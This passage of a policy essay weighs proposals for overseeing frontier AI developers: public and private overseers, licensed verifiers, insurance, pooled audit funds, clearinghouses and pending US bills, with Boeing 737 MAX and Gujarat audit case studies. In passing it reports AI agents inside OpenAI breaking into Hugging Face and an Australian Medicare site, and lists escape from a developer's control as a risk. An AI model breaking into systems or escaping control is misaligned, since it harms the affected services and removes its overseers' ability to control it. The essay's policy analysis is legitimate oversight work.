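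METR's reports can make the more open companies look worse. For example, readers know that Anthropic miscounted a survey answer because the company let METR look. A company that never invites METR in avoids this kind of criticism, and METR cannot make it cooperate.

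## Proposals that combine government and outside oversight

Most recent proposals for overseeing frontier AI combine public and private overseers, so that each can make up for the other's weaknesses. For example, METR, an outside evaluator, cannot force a company to give it access, and a president can silence a government testing centre. How well this combination works depends partly on whether the two kinds of overseer miss different dangers.

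### How much a second overseer adds

If one overseer misses a danger with probability *a* and another misses it with probability *b*, the probability that both miss it is:

ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

Here *r* is the correlation between the two overseers' misses. It is 0 if one missing a danger doesn't change the chance that the other misses it too, and 1 if they always miss the same dangers.

Nobody has measured these quantities for AI, so the following numbers are invented. If each overseer misses 30 per cent of dangers, the share that both miss is 9 per cent when *r* is 0, 19.5 per cent when it is 0.5, and 30 per cent when it is 1, where the second overseer catches nothing that the first missed.

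Independence can matter as much as skill. If the correlation between the two overseers' misses, *r*, is 0.5, halving both miss rates from 30 to 15 per cent cuts the share of dangers that escape both overseers from 19.5 to 8.6 per cent. Removing the correlation instead cuts it to 9 per cent. Misses tend to be correlated if both overseers rely on the same company documents or come from the same small circle, as many of the physicists who assessed missile defence did. The correlation can even be negative if each overseer deliberately looks where the other does not.

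A second overseer can also raise false alarms. If a warning from either overseer is enough to stop a product, one false alarm can keep a useful product off the market. Requiring warnings from both would prevent some of these mistakes, but two independent overseers who each miss 30 per cent of dangers would then let 51 per cent through.

### From detection to action

Combining overseers can help even if neither gets better at finding dangers. In another invented example, outsiders detect 70 per cent of dangers but get action on only 20 per cent of those, so they stop 14 per cent of all dangers. The government detects 40 per cent and acts on 60 per cent of those, so it stops 24 per cent. If all these steps are independent, the two working separately stop about 35 per cent.

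Suppose the state also acts on what outsiders find. Together the two groups detect 82 per cent of dangers, and if the state acts on 60 per cent of those, it stops about 49 per cent of all dangers. The improvement comes entirely from getting outsiders' findings to someone with power. The state can also help outsiders, as when New York's lawsuit produced the trial register that outsiders used to study Avandia.

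The 49 per cent figure is based on the assumption that officials would take an outsider's warning as seriously as their own. They may not, since FDA managers resisted David Graham's warning about Vioxx even though he worked for the agency.

### Dividing the tests

Stein and colleagues would divide the work by type of test. Public bodies would take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those in which testers can see some or all of a model's inner workings. Private auditors, under public oversight, would check how companies make safety decisions and protect their models from theft. They could also run tests that need only a model's answers.

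The proposal draws on a comparison of nine industries. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where an accident could hurt many bystanders, where experts understood the risks poorly, where the evidence was sensitive or expensive to check, and where a few firms dominated the market. Public bodies are slow to hire, but this matters less when they have few companies to inspect. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI. It suggests that with about five frontier developers, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than private ones.

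Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for this work. The American government's testing centre could not afford that many. Its entire annual budget of $10 million would pay for about 80 nuclear cybersecurity analysts at the typical salary Stein and colleagues give, $122,000.

Their plan would let government testers see more than they do now, and would leave routine checks to people who can do them faster. But dividing the work gives each danger only one overseer, so no one else would catch what that overseer misses. The most sensitive tests would also go to the government, the overseer most likely to keep the results secret. Giving a few outsiders clearance to repeat some of those tests would reduce both problems.

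### Private auditors under public supervision

Brundage and colleagues would have private auditors do most of the oversight, because they doubt that governments alone have enough expertise or speed. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its internal use of AI, and see confidential records under strict controls. The public might get a redacted report, while the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator got the full one. Audit findings would expire when the facts behind them changed, for example after a major change to a model.

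Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much an auditor has taken on trust. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider the first level the best of current practice and recommend it for frontier AI generally. They recommend the second for the leading developers in the near future, and concede that the top two are not yet feasible. Such a label would have been useful on METR's heavily redacted report about Anthropic.

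One proposal to keep outside auditors honest is an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created this non-profit body in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, to inspect and discipline the firms that audit listed companies. In about 46 per cent of the audits it reviewed in its 2023 inspections, the board found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The rate among all audits is probably lower, because the board deliberately picks many risky ones. Investors could not have found these failures themselves.

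The accounting board is also vulnerable to politics. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a provision that would have abolished it and transferred its duties to the government's securities regulator, but the Senate left the provision out.

This design would give outsiders much better access without requiring the government to hire hundreds of testers. It might also create a profession that depends on the industry. Several authors work for organisations that could gain business from the design, such as METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company, although authorship does not imply agreement with every claim.

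### Licensed verifiers

A related proposal would turn auditing into a competitive market. The state would set a safety level and license independent verification organisations, or verifiers, to certify that developers had reached it. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed this idea under the name "regulatory markets", and the non-profit Fathom has turned a version by the policy analyst Dean Ball into model legislation. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay published by both AI Frontiers and the Institute for Law and AI, gives this history and opposes the idea.

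Supporters argue that legislators understand AI less well than developers do, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, said in a statement on Capitol Releases that a competitive market of verifiers would work better if they were "accountable for real-world outcomes". A verifier can also lose its licence, which gives the state some control over an evaluator it does not employ.

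Developers would usually choose and pay the verifiers, so competition among verifiers could reward leniency. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five verifiers each independently catch 70 per cent of dangers. If a company can consult all five in private and publish only the most favourable verdict, the published verdict will identify a danger only when all five catch it, which happens about 17 per cent of the time. The law could forbid this practice. To guard against leniency, Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers.

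American states have begun to try the idea. Connecticut passed a 2026 law creating a pilot in which a state department may approve up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help a company defend itself in court but would not fully protect it. A failed California bill, SB 813, would have gone further by letting developers earn protection from liability. That protection could make oversight worse, because a certificate granted too leniently would block a lawsuit that might have exposed the danger. Virginia has asked a state commission to study verifiers.

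### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation provides a cautionary example of delegated certification. Starting in 2009, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let a unit of Boeing's own employees approve much of the company's work on the agency's behalf. These employees were less independent than a licensed verifier would be, so this is an extreme case of a company paying the people who certify it.

By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for Boeing's 737 MAX, a new version of an existing airliner. Its MCAS system automatically pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft carried two. During development Boeing made MCAS stronger by letting it move part of the tail up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The Transportation Department's inspector general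 reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents describing the change. Some of the agency's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers did not.

In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. The FAA told pilots how to respond if the fault recurred. That December, the agency estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019 a second crash, in Ethiopia, killed 157 people.

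A House committee's 2020 report described how delegating work to Boeing employees had made it harder for the FAA to see the problem. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents who worked on the FAA's behalf said they perceived undue pressure. Some employees in that role knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, but they did not tell the FAA.

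Most other countries' regulators normally relied heavily on the FAA's certification, so having many regulators added little protection when the FAA missed the problem. After the second crash, China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the United States did, and Europe's regulator carried out its own review before letting it fly again.

The FAA had reasons to delegate. Fatal accidents on American airlines had become very rare, and the agency's acting head told senators in 2019 that taking back all the delegated work would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. More independent certifiers might have caught the flaw earlier, but delegation does not explain why the FAA left the aircraft in service after estimating future crashes. By December 2018 the agency knew about the danger and judged that it could wait for the repair.

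In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individuals who act on its behalf, and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with them. An AI law could include both measures from the start.

### Insurance

AI Frontiers would require developers to buy liability insurance instead of certificates. An insurer that overlooks a danger may have to pay for the damage, so it has reason to inspect developers carefully and charge reckless ones more. In 1866, for example, a company in Hartford, Connecticut, began insuring steam boilers and inspecting them, because it lost money whenever one exploded.

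Insurers learned which boilers were dangerous because boilers exploded often, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. Some insurers don't want to cover AI at all. Brundage and colleagues mention requests to exclude it from policies, and want governments to approve or reject these requests quickly.

An insurer's losses also stop at the limit of the policy. If a developer has $1 billion of coverage, its insurer loses no more in a $100 billion disaster than in a $1 billion one, so the insurer has little extra reason to prevent the larger one. US nuclear law raises the limit by pooling the risk. The operator of each large power station buys $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, the owners of all the reactors contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. Congress would have to decide what to do about any damage beyond that.

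Insurance might reduce the leniency that comes from developers paying their own certifiers. It could also lead to earlier action, since a developer that cannot get cover cannot legally operate. But insurers would have little interest in harms that courts do not compensate, such as a gradual loss of skills, because nobody could claim for them. Insurers also have no commercial reason to publish what they find, so outsiders might learn the price of a policy without learning why it was expensive.

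### Pooled funding and a clearinghouse

Another way to stop developers from buying leniency is to make all of them pay into a common fund and have somebody else choose the auditors and pay them from it. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this can work. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In results published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues found that auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were higher.

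The researchers changed the audit rules for a random half of 473 factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less.

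The Gujarat experiment is much better evidence than most proposals for AI oversight have. But it changed several things at once, so a pooled fund alone might achieve less. Repeating a pollution measurement is also easier than checking a judgement about whether a model is safe. Gujarat had enough auditors to assign them at random, whereas few organisations can evaluate frontier AI. Whoever ran the fund, whether a government or a board full of companies, could also appoint friendly auditors. A levy on developers would at least mean that auditors didn't depend on a yearly vote in Congress, which is how OTA lost its funding.

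A clearinghouse would collect findings from evaluators, employees and companies, compare them, and pass the serious ones to someone with the power to act. NASA has run a similar system for aviation since 1976. It collects confidential reports of safety problems from pilots and other aviation workers, removes the names, and shares the reports with the FAA and the public. NASA has no power to punish anyone, so people have less reason to stay quiet.

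A clearinghouse might have connected doctors' early reports about thalidomide, and today it could let an evaluator at one AI company learn of a failure found elsewhere. However, it cannot make anyone act on the reports it collects. In late 2018 American pilots complained about the 737 MAX through NASA's reporting system, and one captain called the flight manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient", but the aircraft stayed in service until the second crash.

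Sharing information could also make each side less careful. Officials may assume auditors have checked something, while the auditors assume the government would have warned them. In the earlier invented example, suppose the outsiders' detection rate fell from 70 to 40 per cent for this reason, and the state's from 40 to 20 per cent. Together they would stop only about 31 per cent of dangers, fewer than the 35 per cent they stopped while working separately. To guard against this, a clearinghouse could ask overseers to record their conclusions before they see anyone else's.

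### The bills before Congress

As of early December 2026, no federal law requires any of these arrangements for frontier AI. Members of Congress have three main proposals, and Anthropic has privately offered lawmakers a fourth:

| Proposal | Status | Who tests | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | July version in committee; summary of a revised version published on 19 November | Private verifiers | Commerce secretary, by emergency order |
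| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December | Private verifiers | A new regulator in the Commerce Department, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce secretary |
| Anthropic's draft | Leaked in October | Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | The government, for narrowly defined imminent risks |

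Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan published a summary of an updated version in November and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 4 December that Obernolte had not formally joined the new version. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

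The July version is a fairly detailed example of the licensed-verifier model. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the largest developers would have to retain a verifier that could see unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it to the commerce secretary, who could then suspend the model, even if only the company's own staff were using it. METR's present arrangements have no such link between an outsider's findings and government power. The GAO, which audits for Congress, would report each year on whether verifiers were still independent of the industry.

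The same version would leave a private company, the verifier, to make a difficult moral judgement about whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. No analysis can settle that, as Ashton Carter conceded about missile defence, and the verifier would be working for a paying customer. The July bill also gave one new official, an under secretary of commerce, 180 days to write the licensing rules. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises how little the bill did to set up that official's office.

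Large developers would have to publish a redacted version of an annual audit that checks whether they follow their own safety plans. The summary mentions no such requirement for the verifiers' broader assessments of whether those plans are good enough. The public could therefore learn that a company had followed its plans but not whether they were adequate.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would require approval before a company released an advanced model. In September, Schiff (2026) had praised placing "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. Under the bill, a dangerous model would stay off the market by default, much as thalidomide did while Frances Kelsey waited for better evidence. Because approval would rely on private verifiers' assessments,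 the bill's value depends heavily on who chooses and pays the verifiers. If developers do, the government might merely be endorsing a favourable report that the developer had paid for.

The SAFE AI Act avoids that conflict by having the government do the testing. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and have since produced the discussion draft. Because Maloy is a Republican, the Act is the only one of the three current congressional proposals with support from both parties. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release. Testing before internal use matters a good deal because the agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare site were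 both working inside OpenAI.

Hashim and colleagues call SAFE the strongest of the three. It would set binding safety standards, let the federal testing centre limit how fast a model's capabilities grow, and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. That liability could give insurers a reason to inspect developers. Most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force, but the commerce secretary's emergency powers would begin almost immediately.

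Government evaluators who spend years inside a company may come to see its problems as its managers do. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which also stations inspectors at the sites they oversee, normally moves them within seven years. Political pressure would be harder to prevent. If a president wanted good news about American AI, government evaluators could find it as hard to publish bad results as the federal testing centre apparently does now. Private auditors with similar access would provide a check on the government evaluators, but a second group would also increase the risk of leaks.

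Anthropic's draft bill, as described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), goes less far. It would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. This would rule out a bonus for approval, but an evaluator could still hope that a mild report would win it the next contract. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control.

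Anthropic called these sensible policies that it had been advocating since June. Hashim argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today (*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, 2026). The July FRONTIER bill carries a similar risk, since its emergency orders would become the only way federal officials could restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk. Clear limits protect developers from arbitrary orders but also prevent officials from acting on a danger the drafters did not foresee.

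Both texts define catastrophe almost identically, with thresholds of about 50 casualties or $1 billion. Neither would do much about the everyday harms, such as discrimination, that METR and the government testers already neglect.

Campaigners want the government to set the rules even where private auditors do the checking. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other organisations asked senators in September to set binding standards, require independent audits and avoid weakening strong state laws. They have had some success on the last point. The July version of FRONTIER would have stopped states from adding their own rules on frontier AI audits and incident reports, but none of the three current congressional proposals overrides stronger state laws. State regulators could then catch some of what a federal regulator misses, if federal and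 state regulators do not all rely on the same verifiers.

AI companies may have outside auditors before Congress decides anything. On 3 December, the White House's AI task force and company leaders set an end-of-month deadline for hiring external safety auditors under a non-binding accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The six companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). SpaceX owns xAI, which is not among METR's listed partners, so the accord could bring outside auditors to a company where METR has not worked. But all six companies have to find auditors within four weeks, and few auditors are qualified. Each company will hire its own, and the accord gives the government no legal means to punish a company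 that picks a lenient auditor or ignores a critical report.
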